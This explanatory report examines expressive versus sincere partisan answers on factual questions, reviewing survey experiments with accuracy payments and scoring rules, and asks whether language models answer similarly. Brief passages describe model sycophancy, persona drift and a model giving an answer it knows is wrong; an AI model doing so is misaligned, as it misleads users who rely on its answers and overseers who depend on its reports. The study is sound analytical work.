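# Expressive and Sincere Answers by Language Models on Politically Contested Facts

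## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Supporters of rival political parties often give different answers to questions of fact, and their answers tend to favor their own side. Political scientists have argued for more than two decades over whether they believe what they tell pollsters. The same doubt now arises about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from human writing, some of it partisan, and people ask them political questions. A model's answer on a disputed point may be a stable estimate of what is true, or it may repeat what one political camp habitually writes.

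Unemployment under Barack Obama is one example. In December 2016, Public Policy Polling asked 1,224 registered American voters whether the unemployment rate had "increased or decreased since Barack Obama became President" (*Trump Remains Unpopular; Voters Prefer Obama on SCOTUS Pick*, 2016). Among people who had voted for Donald Trump, 67% said it had increased and 20% said it had decreased. Among Hillary Clinton's voters, 18% said it had increased and 74% said it had decreased. The rate had fallen from 7.8% when Obama took office to 4.7% in December 2016, according to the World Economic Forum's *This is how Obama's performance on jobs compares to his predecessors* (2017).

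In this report, a *contested fact* is a factual question with a checkable answer on which political camps tend to answer differently. The *partisan gap* is the difference between the average factual answers of two parties' supporters. If "increased" counts as 1 and any other reply as 0, the gap between the two candidates' voters is 0.67 minus 0.18, or 49 percentage points.

Democrats do the same when the good news reflects well on a Republican. *Beyond the Running Tally* (Bartels, 2002) analyzed a national survey from 1988, at the end of Ronald Reagan's presidency. Inflation had dropped from 13.5% to 4.1% since 1980, yet more than half of strong Democrats said it had got worse, against 13% of strong Republicans. In the same survey, the two parties' strongest supporters agreed closely about what had happened to defense spending and the budget deficit, so a political question is not always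 contested in the sense meant here. *Partisan Bias in Surveys* (Bullock and Lenz, 2019) reviewed the American evidence and found average gaps of around 12% to 15% of the possible maximum, so a gap of 49 points is not typical.

### One wrong answer, several sources

Bartels interpreted the 1988 gaps as real bias in how people perceived the country. Bullock and Lenz are less sure, and their running example, unemployment under Obama, shows why.

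Suppose four Trump voters all told the pollster that unemployment had risen, and the poll recorded the same answer for each. The first believes it, having heard it many times, and would bet money on it. The second has no idea, so she searches her memory for anything relevant and, because she dislikes Obama, recalls a closed factory and a cousin's layoff. The third has no idea either and relies on a rule of thumb that Democrats run the economy badly. The fourth knows that the rate fell, but says it rose because he will not give Obama the credit.

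Bullock and Lenz sort these cases by motive. An accuracy motive is the desire to give a correct response, and a partisan directional motive is the desire to support one's party by answering in a certain way. In the fourth voter, the directional motive outweighs the accuracy motive, which they call cheerleading. The second voter makes a *congenial inference*, a guess that an unsure respondent forms on the spot and that leans towards what suits the party. The third voter is harder to classify. If he uses his rule of thumb because it flatters his side, he is also making a congenial inference. But he may be trying as hard as he can to be right. Someone who knows nothing about inflation under Reagan except that Reagan was a Republican has only that clue to go on, and will use it even if he cares only about accuracy.

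The definition of sincerity therefore has to refer to what a speaker would do under other conditions. A *sincere answer* is one that matches what the speaker would rely on if only being right mattered. An *expressive answer* is one given because it praises, attacks or signals membership of a side, whatever the speaker believes. The first voter is sincere and the fourth expressive. The third is sincere if his rule of thumb is what he would use with money at stake. The second falls between the two definitions because she is not hiding a better answer but might have found one had she cared more about being right. Much of the dispute over survey evidence concerns people like her. Researchers usually try to separate the two kinds of answer with an *accuracy payment*, which is money promised to a respondent for each correct answer. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) found in *Partisan Bias in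 Factual Beliefs about Politics* that small payments sharply narrowed the partisan gap.

Sincerity is separate from truth. The first voter is sincere and wrong, but a voter can also be insincere and right, which is easier to overlook. For a Democrat, the correct answer about unemployment also reflects well on Obama, so a Clinton voter who knew nothing about the labor market could have got the question right by choosing the answer that favored Obama. The 74% of Clinton voters who answered correctly may therefore include many who did not know the answer. A test for expressive answering that examines only wrong answers will miss all of them.

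Expressive answering also differs from lying, as most people use that word. A liar wants the hearer to believe something false, but the fourth voter may not care what the pollster believes about unemployment. He uses the question to say what he thinks of the president, much as a football supporter insists that the referee is blind. Some expressive answers are still lies, while others are true.

The inquiry depends on keeping to questions of fact, which Bullock and Lenz define as questions about statements whose truth can be learned. Whether Obama was good for American workers is a question of opinion. People can agree on every number and still disagree about it, so there is no correct answer against which to measure sincerity. Wording can blur this distinction. A respondent who thinks the real unemployment rate should count people who have given up looking for work may sincerely deny that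 it fell, because he has a different quantity in mind. Bartels considered this kind of explanation for the 1988 gaps and thought it far-fetched, but a question can rule it out by naming the official statistic and the dates.

The answer to a factual question need not exist yet, as long as it eventually will. PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* describes a survey in which more than 2,800 Americans, some of them for a $2 bonus, predicted growth, unemployment and inflation figures that had not been released, so they could not look up the answers.

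### Degrees of belief and how to score them

A yes-or-no poll doesn't record how sure people are of their answers. Bullock and Lenz treat a belief as a probability distribution over the possible answers, and they count a person as believing a statement if he gives it a probability above one half. A voter who is 51% sure that unemployment rose and a voter who is 99% sure both count as believers, though a single news story might change the first voter's mind. A *credence* is a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Researchers can ask people for their credences directly or infer them from bets and other decisions, and a credence inferred this way is called a *revealed belief*. For example, a person who willingly pays 40 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if unemployment rose acts as though the probability that it rose were at least 0.4, even if he tells a pollster otherwise.

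*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the claims are true. If a speaker gives 70% to each of 100 claims, about 70 of them should turn out true; if only 50 do, the speaker is overconfident. Good overall calibration can still hide a partisan lean. If 50 of those claims favor Republicans and 25 of them are true, while the other 50 favor Democrats and 45 of them are true, the total is 70 and the speaker looks perfectly calibrated. But the speaker gave 70% to both groups, overrating the claims that favor Republicans (50% true) and underrating those that favor Democrats (90% true). On contested facts, calibration therefore needs to be checked separately for the claims that favor each side.

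A speaker can also be well calibrated while saying little. Someone who answers 50% to every item on a list where half the items are true is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which items are true. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) says that a forecaster should aim for sharpness, meaning concentrated probabilities, subject to calibration. We need a single score that accounts for both and gives the speaker no reason to report a probability other than the one they believe.

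Weather forecasters needed such a score early on. The one now in commonest use goes back to a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. For a yes-or-no question it is the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better. Take a speaker whose credence in some claim is 0.7 and who is deciding what to report:

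| Reported probability | Penalty if true | Penalty if false | Expected penalty at credence 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The last column weights the two penalties by 0.7 and 0.3. The honest report does best, and this is no accident of the numbers chosen. For a credence *q* and a report *r*, the expected penalty is

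*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*r* − *q*)².

The speaker controls only the final term, which is smallest when *r* equals *q*. A *proper scoring rule* is a scoring formula under which reporting one's actual credence gives the best expected score. Gneiting and Raftery call the rule strictly proper when no other report does equally well. Many natural-looking formulas fail. If the penalty were the distance between report and outcome, without the square, the honest report of 0.7 would have an average penalty of 0.42 and a report of 1.0 only 0.30, so people would have a reason to exaggerate. A flat payment for picking the right option has a milder defect, because it gives people a reason to name the likelier answer but no reason to reveal whether they are 51% or 99% sure of it.

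The proof of propriety assumes that the speaker cares only about the score. Suppose a partisan also enjoys leaning towards the party, and that this enjoyment is worth *b* points for each unit the report moves that way. The best report is then *q* + *b*/2 (so long as that stays below 1), because a small departure from honesty loses very few points under a squared penalty. If *b* is 0.2, a partisan with a credence of 0.7 reports 0.8. Multiplying the stakes by ten cuts this shading to a tenth. Expressive shading should therefore shrink as an experimenter raises the stakes, while a sincere error should stay the same unless the higher stakes also make people think harder.

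### How a language model comes to answer

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, *pre-training*, they train it on a huge collection of books, news articles, code and forum threads to predict what comes next in a document. The result is a *base model*. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that continuing a worked multiplication takes arithmetic, and continuing a speech by Obama takes some model of Obama. In the second, *post-training*, developers turn the base model into an assistant. They feed it dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust it so that the assistant's replies come closer to what they want, often by rewarding replies that human raters prefer.

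A *persona* is the speaker in whose voice a model writes, whether a prompt or post-training assigned that speaker. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines it more strictly as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona, because they express the same values in both.

The puzzle about the four voters also applies to language models because they can take on personas. If a base model is given the opening of an angry forum post by a Trump supporter in 2016, a good prediction of the next line may well be that unemployment has gone up, because many such people said so. After the opening of a government table of unemployment rates, a good prediction is the true figure. Neither prediction is a mistake by the standard of pre-training. The model can have learned the correct number and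 still produce the wrong one whenever the text suggests a speaker who would get it wrong.

Post-training is supposed to produce an assistant that answers accurately. Marks and colleagues regard this assistant as a character that the model enacts, and they think it sensible to ascribe beliefs to the character but much riskier to ascribe them to the underlying network. (Whether the network has beliefs at all is a separate question.) They do not claim that this picture is complete. Anthropic's shorter account, *The persona selection model*, adds that longer and more intensive post-training may make future systems less persona-like. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B during a conversation with a simulated user in emotional distress, and found that the persona drifted away from the assistant as the exchange went on. One answer to one prompt is therefore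 weak evidence of what a model would say in another setting.

The user's politics may also influence the answer. *Sycophancy* means shifting an answer towards what the user seems to believe, without new evidence, and raters who like to be agreed with would reward it. Expressive answering also changes the reply without new evidence, but sycophancy favours whichever side the user appears to be on. Researchers have an advantage over pollsters because they can examine a model's internal activity. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on that activity to predict, for example, whether a statement is true, and researchers can compare its output with what the model writes.

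### Why it matters which source an answer has

Whether human voters believe the false answers they give matters for democratic accountability. Bullock and Lenz describe an anti-tax voter who wrongly believes that an incumbent raised taxes, and so cannot reward the incumbent for having cut them. If he knows the truth and only tells pollsters otherwise, he still can. Some commentators have therefore called expressive responding "good news for democracy". Malka and Adelman (2022), in *Expressive Survey Responding*, judge the evidence for insincere answering limited and ambiguous. They also argue that the factual claims people drop under experimental pressure were often interchangeable justifications for a loyalty that guides their votes either way. If they are right, learning that a voter's answer was insincere is less reassuring than one would hope.

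The difference between a false belief and an expressive habit matters because people act on a model's answers and developers have to decide what to fix. Developers can address a false belief with better information, such as cleaner training data or access to official statistics when the model answers. If the problem is an expressive habit, the model already has the correct figure, and more copies of it may not change the habit, so the question or the training has to change instead. Training a misinformed model to sound neutral would make its error harder to notice, and the error would still affect any forecast or budget the model helped prepare. A model with an expressive habit might get the same budget right and give the wrong number only when asked about the president.

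## Surveys that pay for correct answers

If people give answers that favor their party only because they lose nothing by it, paying them for correct answers should change what they say. Bullock and colleagues modeled what such a test could show before they ran it, and their model is also useful for interpreting the later experiments.

### A model of expressive answering

Suppose a question has two possible answers, one flattering to Democrats and one to Republicans. In the model, a respondent cares about being right, earning money and backing the party. Let *p* be the probability that the respondent gives to an answer, *I* the payment for getting it right, and *c* the respondent's taste for cheering. Let *e* be 1 for the answer that favors the respondent's own party and 0 for the other. The expected value of choosing an answer is then

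(1 + *I*) × *p* + *c* × *e*.

The 1 represents the satisfaction a respondent gets from giving a true answer, and the other terms are measured relative to it. When *I* equals 1, the respondent values the money as much as that satisfaction.

Suppose a pollster asks Dale, an imaginary Republican, whether unemployment rose or fell under Obama. Dale thinks there is only a 0.2 chance that it rose, but he enjoys criticizing Obama, and his *c* is 0.9. Without payment, "rose" is worth 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1 to him and "fell" is worth 0.8, so he says it rose. If the pollster offers a payment with *I* = 1, "rose" is worth 2 × 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.3 and "fell" is worth 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, so he gives the answer he believes. In general, a partisan gives the party's answer whenever *c* is larger than (1 + *I*)(1 − 2*p*), where *p* is the probability the partisan assigns to that answer. Dale's *c* is above this threshold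 without payment (0.6) but below it with payment (1.2), so the payment changes his answer.

The same payment has no effect on Frank, a Republican who really believes that unemployment rose. It also has no effect on Erin, who has almost no idea whether it did. Her taste for cheering is mild (0.3), but she gives a rise a 0.45 chance, so the other answer is only slightly more likely to win the money. She would switch only if the payment were worth more than twice as much to her as being right. If she thought the two answers equally likely, no payment would change her answer.

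Bullock and colleagues therefore added a third option, a "don't know" that earns a smaller but certain payment. Its value is a fixed satisfaction in admitting ignorance plus the money. In their own illustration these are 0.5 and 0.75, which makes 1.25 in total, while *I* stays at 1. With those values, the three Republicans behave as follows:

| Respondent | Chance given to a rise | Taste for cheering | Unpaid | Paid if correct | Also paid for "don't know" |
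|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dale | 0.2 | 0.9 | "Rose" | "Fell" | "Fell" |
| Erin | 0.45 | 0.3 | "Rose" | "Rose" | "Don't know" |
| Frank | 0.9 | 0.3 | "Rose" | "Rose" | "Rose" |

Paying for correct answers separates Dale from the others, and also paying for "don't know" separates Erin from Frank. A gap that remains when surveys pay only for correct answers is weak evidence of sincere disagreement, since it may come from people like Erin.

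The model assumes that *p* is fixed, so money can change what people report but not what they think. If the offer of money makes someone search her memory more evenly before answering, *p* changes, and the experimenter will mistake a sincere inference that favored her side for cheering.

### What small payments did to the gap

The first experiment ran in October 2008 as part of the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, an internet survey of American adults. Of 626 participants, 312 were offered no reward for accuracy. For the other 314, each correct answer added an entry in a drawing for a $200 Amazon gift certificate, and their average chance of winning was about 1 in 100. The analysis covers the 419 participants who identified as Democrats or Republicans.

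Participants had 20 seconds to answer each of twelve questions. Ten were about partisan matters, such as the change in casualties in Iraq between 2007 and 2008 and the economy under George W. Bush. The other two, on the price of gold and the date of Bangladesh's independence, were there to detect people looking up answers. Paid participants did no better on those two than unpaid ones, so there was little sign of cheating.

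Bullock and colleagues scored every answer from 0 (most Republican) to 1 (most Democratic). On the eight questions where the unpaid group showed a clear partisan gap, the gap averaged 0.118 in that group and 0.053 in the paid group, a 55% reduction. Choosing questions by the unpaid group's answers probably exaggerates the reduction a little, because some questions will have shown a clear gap by chance. But this excluded only two of the ten questions, so the bias can't be large.

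The payments were small, worth about 17 cents per correct answer if answering everything correctly doubled a person's chance of winning. But they also weakened the link between people's factual answers and their voting intentions. A one-standard-deviation shift towards Democratic answers was associated with a 22-point higher probability of intending to vote for Obama without payment, and a 13-point higher probability with it. Part of the apparent effect of factual beliefs on votes was probably due to party loyalty influencing both people's answers and their voting intentions.

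The second experiment, in 2012, recruited its subjects through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Participants first answered five questions without any reward for accuracy. Then they answered seven more, made up of two new questions and the same five again, under one of these arrangements:

- 156 people received a flat 50 cents for the seven questions.
- 534 people earned between 10 cents and $1 for each correct answer, with the amount set at random.
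- 660 people had the same offer and could also choose "don't know" for 20%, 25% or 33% of the payment for a correct answer.

The analysis again kept only Democrats and Republicans, 795 in all. They answered by moving a slider along a scale, and an answer counted as correct if the slider overlapped the true figure. On the ten questions that had shown a partisan gap before the payments began, the gap was 0.145 with the flat fee, 0.058 with payment for correct answers (a 60% reduction), and 0.028 with payment for "don't know" as well (a reduction of about 80%). For the change in unemployment under Bush, these gaps mean that Democrats' answers were higher than Republicans' by 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points, respectively.

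Larger payments generally reduced the partisan gap more, though the evidence is weak. The gap was 56% smaller at 10 cents and 80% smaller at $1, but the difference between those two effects barely passes a lenient statistical test, and 75 cents reduced the gap less than 10 cents did. These percentages come from the 2013 working paper. The abstract of Bullock and colleagues' 2015 article doesn't include any.

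### What "don't know" reveals about uncertainty

When "don't know" paid, it made up nearly half of all answers (47.8%). The slider covered a fifth of the scale, so a blind guess would win about one time in five and earn, on average, the same as a certain payment of 20% of the prize. Anyone who could rule out even a fifth of the scale would win about one time in four and should have guessed. But when "don't know" paid 20% of the prize, 46% of answers were "don't know", and Bullock and colleagues conclude that these people saw every part of the scale as almost equally likely to contain the right answer.

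That goes somewhat too far. People who dislike gambling will take a certain 20 cents over a one-in-four chance of a dollar. The model also assumes that people get some satisfaction from admitting ignorance, which would lead those who know a little to say they don't know. Still, a large share of respondents clearly had no firm belief where an ordinary survey would have recorded one.

Whether the people who chose "don't know" had been giving insincere partisan answers is a separate question. The researchers put every "don't know" at the same point on the scale for both parties, so each one automatically narrows the gap. If 47.8% of answers move to that point and the rest stay as divided as before, the gap should fall from 0.058 to about 0.030. The observed gap was 0.028. So those who still gave an answer were about as divided as the group paid only for correct answers, and those who chose "don't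 know" had been contributing their full share of the gap.

Some of them will have been like Erin and given the party's answer because they could think of nothing better. Others may have had a sincere hunch. For example, a Republican might get nothing from cheering for her party but think there is a 0.55 probability that unemployment rose. With the values used above, "rose" is worth 1.1 to her and "don't know" is worth 1.25, so she too takes the certain payment. The extra 20-percentage-point reduction therefore measures how much of the gap depends on weak beliefs, some of which are sincere.

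### Asking for accuracy without paying for it

In *You Cannot be Serious* (2013, published in a journal in 2015), Prior, Sood and Khanna tested whether money was needed at all. Their participants came from a panel that the survey company Knowledge Networks had recruited by dialing random telephone numbers, so they were closer to the general public than Mechanical Turk workers are.

In the first study, 618 people answered five questions about the economy in the two weeks before the 2004 election, and a random subset earned $1 for each correct answer. In the second, 1,511 people answered five questions in March and April 2008. A third of them earned $2 for each correct answer. Another third earned nothing extra but read that the questions had right and wrong answers and that it was "really important" for the research to answer as accurately as possible. The rest received neither the payment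 nor the message. The questions covered unemployment, the federal debt, health insurance, the estate tax, and either poverty or gas prices, and none had a "don't know" option.

Prior and colleagues recorded whether each answer made conditions look worse than they were, about right, or better. Without incentives, 55% of Democrats' answers and 42% of Republicans' overstated the country's economic problems. One would expect this gap from partisans, since Bush was president throughout. Payment cut the gap by about half, and so did the appeal. The appeal's effect was slightly smaller than that of the $2, but the difference could be due to chance.

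The 2008 figures exclude some partisans. Many Republicans had come to disapprove of Bush by then, so it was unclear which answer would please them. The researchers dropped the 40% of Republicans in the sample who disapproved of his handling of the economy, along with the few Democrats who approved of him.

The second study also varied the questions. Half the participants saw versions that mentioned President Bush and half saw versions that didn't. The table gives the partisan difference in the probability of overstating economic problems:

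| Question wording | No incentive | Payment or appeal |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of Bush | 16 points | 5 points |
| Bush mentioned | 22 points | 16 points |

Naming the president seems to have widened the gap, although that increase, taken by itself, could be chance. It clearly weakened the effect of the incentives, which closed more than two thirds of the gap on the neutral questions but only about a quarter when the question named Bush. In the model, the name raises *c*, so a payment that was large enough for a neutral question may be too small for one that names the president.

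Participants had earlier answered 13 unrelated questions about politics. Without incentives, the partisan gap was wider among people who knew more, as earlier research had found. With incentives, the gap was about the same at every level of knowledge, and as small as it had been among the least informed without them. This fits Dale's story better than Frank's, because people who follow politics closely are more likely both to remember the correct figure and to care which party it helps.

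Both studies limited the time for each question so that participants could not easily search for answers. In the second study the limit was 45 seconds, with another 45 for anyone who had not yet answered. Excluding slow answers changed the results little, even when a 30-second cutoff removed 42% of all answers. Participants who had a dial-up connection or took the survey through a television set could hardly have looked anything up in time, yet they responded to the incentives in the same way as everyone else.

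A polite appeal seems to work about as well as a $2 payment, so one should be cautious about estimating how much money a partisan answer is worth to people. Bullock and colleagues inferred from their first experiment that more than half of the gap may come from people who value a partisan answer at less than 17 cents. But the appeal and the payment may both work by making it clear that a question is about fact rather than opinion. Prior and colleagues lean toward this explanation, concluding that many partisans treat questions about the economy as questions of opinion unless something prompts them to do otherwise. Their hypothesis also allows for people who had no better answer ready and reached one only by trying harder, a possibility that the model of Bullock and colleagues leaves out.

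### Two experiments around the 2024 election

Most of these studies asked about existing facts. Two newer studies paid people to predict the economy around the time of Donald Trump's return to the presidency, and they reached nearly opposite conclusions.

Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, asked Americans what inflation would be over the next year. They surveyed 1,000 people in September 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and 1,017 in late March 2025, two months into Trump's term. About half of the 2025 respondents had also taken part in 2024. Everyone received $2 immediately and a second payment a year later. The comparison group's second payment was a fixed $4. The others could earn up to $10, depending on how close their forecast came to actual inflation. Some were paid for a forecast made before they saw the Federal Reserve's projections, some for a forecast made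 afterwards, and some for one of the two, chosen at random.

When respondents were not paid for accuracy, supporters of the party out of power expected much higher inflation than supporters of the party in power. In September 2024, Republicans predicted 7.3% on average and Democrats 2.1%. By March 2025, Democrats on average predicted 14.9%, while Republicans predicted that prices would fall by 1.6%.

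Rholes and Wabitsch used the Wasserstein distance to compare the parties' full sets of forecasts, not only their averages. With each party's forecasts lined up from lowest to highest, this is how far, on average, the Democrats' forecasts would have to move to match the Republicans'. In September the distance was 8.6 percentage points for people on the fixed fee and 2.2 for those whose first forecast earned money, a reduction of 75%. In March it was 18.2 and 6.1, a reduction of 66%. They summarize this as a cut of about 70% and attribute most of the disagreement to cheap talk, or answers people give because nothing depends on them.

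The study's best evidence for a partisan motive is that payment mainly moderated the forecasts of the party out of power. Under Biden, it made Republicans' forecasts much less extreme and hardly affected Democrats'. Under Trump, it moderated Democrats' forecasts by about 9 percentage points and had little effect on Republicans'. Carelessness alone would not obviously produce this pattern, but it isn't ruled out, because the party out of power also had the most extreme forecasts without payment and so had the most room to moderate them.

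Paying for accuracy also affected how much participants adjusted their forecasts after seeing the Federal Reserve's projections. On the fixed fee, Republicans adjusted less than Democrats did. When both forecasts could earn money, the parties adjusted by about the same amount, because Democrats adjusted less than they had on the fixed fee. A survey that didn't pay for accuracy would have suggested that Republicans were more resistant to official information.

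In the other experiment, run in April and May 2025, Matthew Graham of Temple University offered some respondents a $2 bonus for correctly predicting unreleased economic figures. According to PsyPost, Republicans without the bonus rated the economy 0.44 standard deviations more favorably than Democrats. With the bonus, the gap was 0.38, a reduction of about 14% that could easily be chance. The bonus did not change the gap when Graham counted only whether people expected conditions to improve, worsen or stay the same.

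| | Inflation forecasts | Unreleased statistics |
|---|---|---|
| When | September 2024 and March 2025 | April and May 2025 |
| Who | 1,000 and 1,017 people on Prolific, an online survey platform | More than 2,800 people on Prolific |
| What they predicted | Inflation a year ahead | Upcoming growth, unemployment and inflation figures |
| Payment | Up to $10, a year later, by accuracy | $2 for the correct number |
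| Measure of the gap | Distance between all forecasts, in percentage points | Difference between averages, in standard deviations |
| Reduction with payment | 75% and 66% | 14%, not significant |

Inattention to the bonus is unlikely to explain Graham's null result. Respondents offered the bonus spent longer on the questions and were more likely to switch to another browser window, apparently to look for information. Graham also had respondents write down their thoughts before guessing, and what they wrote differed little between the paid and unpaid groups. The money made people try harder but didn't change how they reasoned about the economy, as one would expect if most of them meant what they said. Graham warns that the experiment can't rule out small effects.

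### What could reconcile the two results

Timing probably doesn't explain why the surveys' results differ. The later inflation survey closed on March 31, 2025, and Graham's began in April. Opinion may have shifted as Trump's policies took effect, but a few weeks is a short time for most of the disagreement to change from expressive to sincere.

The way each experiment measured the gap probably explains more. A few people who predict 50% inflation can dominate an average or a Wasserstein distance, and payment seems to have been especially good at getting rid of such answers. Rholes and Wabitsch also report medians, which extreme forecasts hardly affect. In March 2025 the median Democrat predicted 5.0% without payment and 4.0% with it, while the median Republican moved from 1.8% to 2.0%. By this measure the gap fell from 3.2 points to 2.0, or by 38%, which is a good deal less than 66%. (These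 medians combine everyone whose first forecast could earn money and everyone whose first forecast could not.)

Payment also narrowed the spread of answers within each party. The middle half of Democrats' forecasts covered 12 percentage points without payment and 3 with it, and for Republicans the range shrank from 8 points to 5. Relative to this spread, the two medians were further apart with payment. So the gap between typical partisans can shrink in percentage points without shrinking in standard deviations, if those are calculated within each party. In March the median Democrat expected more inflation than the median Republican, paid or not, which would fit with Graham seeing no change when he counted only the direction of people's expectations.

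This can't be the whole explanation, because the gap still fell by half when Prior and colleagues ignored the size of people's errors.

The payment rules also differed. If the truth is 2.5% and the reward grows as a forecast gets closer to it, someone who says 15% for effect would earn more by saying 6%. If only the exact number wins a prize, both answers earn nothing, and the respondent has a financial reason to change her answer only if she thinks another number is more likely to be exactly right. In the model, the prize is weighted by that chance. If she thinks her best guess has a one-in-five chance of winning the $2, she gives up at most 40 cents on average by cheering. But 10 cents was enough to shrink the gap on Mechanical Turk, so the small prize is at most part of the explanation.

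Some questions left more room for exaggeration than others. The next official unemployment rate will usually be close to the last one, so anyone who knows the last one has a starting point. Inflation a year ahead is harder to predict, and many people have only a vague idea of inflation anyway. Graham found that guesses about inflation were less stable over time than other answers and reflected people's general view of the economy less well than guesses about growth did.

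Although the correct answers did not exist yet, people in both experiments could look up recent figures and professional forecasts. If paid Democrats and Republicans copied the same forecast, the gap would shrink without revealing what either group had believed before. This may partly have happened in the inflation experiment, where paid answers came closer to professional forecasts. Copying probably doesn't explain the whole reduction, because the medians for paid Democrats and Republicans were still 2 points apart in March 2025. In Graham's experiment, payment led people to search more, but the gap hardly changed.

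Graham (2026), in *Partisan Expressive Responding*, reanalyzed data from 44 American studies with a common method. On average, paying for correct answers reduced the partisan gap by about a third, though the effect varied somewhat between studies. The 38% fall in the median gap in March 2025 is close to that average, the 70% headline figure is well above it, and Graham's own 14% is below it. The most direct way to settle the disagreement would be to ask one sample for both kinds of prediction and randomly assign the two payment rules.

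## Other survey tests and the dispute over sincere error

When payment narrows a partisan gap, some of the unpaid answers must have depended on how little was at stake. But the people who gave them may not have known the correct answers. Payment can make people think harder or report what they expect the researcher to count as correct.

A Republican who thinks the government rigs its unemployment figures might sincerely say, without payment, that unemployment rose under Obama. If he is offered a dollar for the correct answer, he expects the researcher to check it against the official figure, so he says that unemployment fell. The partisan gap shrinks because he has stopped giving his own view. Graham and Yair (2022), in *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, think this problem is especially serious for claims that set a party's supporters against the usual authorities. A question about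 unemployment can avoid the problem by naming the official statistic, but a question about a conspiracy usually can't, because believers distrust whoever would settle the matter.

### Guesses that lean towards the party

The main alternative explanation to deliberate misreporting is congenial inference. Many survey researchers think people rarely have a ready answer to a question about the economy, and instead put one together from whatever comes to mind. Suppose a Republican named Ruth could recall ten things about the economy under a Democratic president, six of them good and four bad. When a pollster asks her, she stops after three. Because she dislikes the president, the first three she recalls are all bad, and she sincerely answers that the economy is getting worse. If offered $2, she keeps going, recalls the other seven, and answers just as sincerely that it is improving.

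Ruth's unpaid answer may be a good guide to her politics, even though it poorly reflects what she remembers. Nobody pays her to search her memory when she argues with her brother or decides how to vote. If she had known all along that the economy was improving, we would learn much less from her unpaid answer about her judgment outside the survey.

Two experiments tried to separate these possibilities. Khanna and Sood (2018) told people about the payment only after they had read the question. By then a respondent has probably begun to form a guess, so the money mainly removes the reason to misreport it. Peterson and Iyengar (2021) let respondents choose which information to consult before answering, and payment did not change their choices. This counts against the idea that payment works by making people search more even-handedly, but it doesn't show how they use the information they find.

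Both explanations predict that strong partisans should respond most to such treatments, since they have the most reason to cheer and the strongest bias in what they recall. The reanalysis of 44 American studies, which found that payment cuts the gap by about a third, tested this prediction. Across all methods, the treatments reduced the gap by 17% among people who only lean towards a party, 27% among weak partisans and 21% among strong ones. More educated people should also respond more, because they can better tell which answer helps their party, but they did not. This is hard to reconcile with what Prior and colleagues found about people who follow politics closely, though years of schooling are a rough measure of political knowledge.

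### Crowd photographs and voting records

The clearest evidence of deliberate misreporting comes from a study that didn't pay respondents for correct answers. After his inauguration in January 2017, Donald Trump claimed that his crowd had been larger than Barack Obama's in 2009. Schaffner and Luks (2018) showed Americans an unlabeled photograph of each crowd and asked which had more people. Obama's crowd was plainly larger, but about 15% of Republicans chose Trump's, compared with 4% of Democrats.

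Poor memory can't explain this difference, because the answer was in front of the respondents. If careless clicking explains wrong answers from 4% of each party, about 11% of Republicans said something they could see was false. Most Republicans gave the right answer, even though it was unwelcome.

Respondents could cheer only if they recognized the photographs, since nothing on the screen showed which crowd was Trump's. Ross and Levy (2023), in *Expressive responding in support of Donald Trump*, repeated the test more than two years after the inauguration and again found that Republicans disproportionately chose the wrong photograph, though the effect was smaller. It may have shrunk because people had become less willing to misreport, or because they had forgotten which photograph was which.

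Few political claims can be tested this way, because the method assumes that nobody could sincerely hold the false belief. That assumption is reasonable for two photographs but not for unemployment figures. According to PsyPost's *Expressive responding*, the replication focused mainly on Republicans, so it could not show whether Democrats would do the same in a case that suited them.

Another test checked survey answers against official records. After Trump attacked voting by mail during the 2020 campaign, researchers asked registered voters in Florida how they usually voted. A sizeable share of the Republicans who usually voted by mail said they usually voted in person. Some may have misremembered, but the evidence of misreporting remained strong when the 44-study reanalysis counted only people who had voted the same way in four elections and so should have easily recalled how they usually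 voted.

### Rumors and the stolen-election claim

The results are very different for some notorious false beliefs. In *Telling the Truth about Believing the Lies?*, Adam Berinsky (2018) tested whether Republicans meant it when they said Obama was a Muslim, and whether Democrats meant it when they said federal officials had known about the September 11 attacks in advance. He tried several ways to discourage insincere answers and found very little expressive responding.

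Graham and Yair applied similar tests to the claim that Joe Biden won the 2020 election only because of voter fraud. They ran four surveys on Mechanical Turk between November 2020 and September 2021, with 13,897 respondents in total.

In one experiment, researchers asked some people to set aside their feelings and report what they believed to be true. Others got the same request with an explanation that people sometimes choose answers they don't believe in order to praise or criticize someone. Respondents then rated the fraud claim from 0 (Biden would definitely have won anyway) to 1 (he definitely won through fraud). Republicans averaged 0.404 with no request. The plain request lowered this by 0.005 and the longer one raised it by 0.019. Both changes could easily be due to chance. Prior and colleagues had found that a similar appeal changed answers about the economy as much as a $2 incentive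 did.

Another test used a *list experiment*, which lets people answer privately. Respondents see several statements and report only how many they agree with, so nobody can tell which ones. Only one group's list includes the sensitive statement, and the difference between the groups' average counts estimates the share of people who agree with it. By this method, 52.7% of Republicans agreed that Biden won only through fraud, compared with 55.0% when asked directly. But the margin of error on the difference is about 10 points either way, so the test could have missed a moderate amount of misreporting.

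People might also endorse the fraud claim to express something else that the survey gives them no other chance to say. Graham and Yair therefore let some respondents first say how much fraud there had been, or whether electing Biden was the wrong decision. Neither opportunity made Republicans less likely to endorse the claim. The same technique has worked elsewhere. Partisans tend to label opinions they share as facts, but do so less if they can first say whether they agree. Graham reports in *Less Partisan but No More Competent* that their answers then became less partisan but no more accurate.

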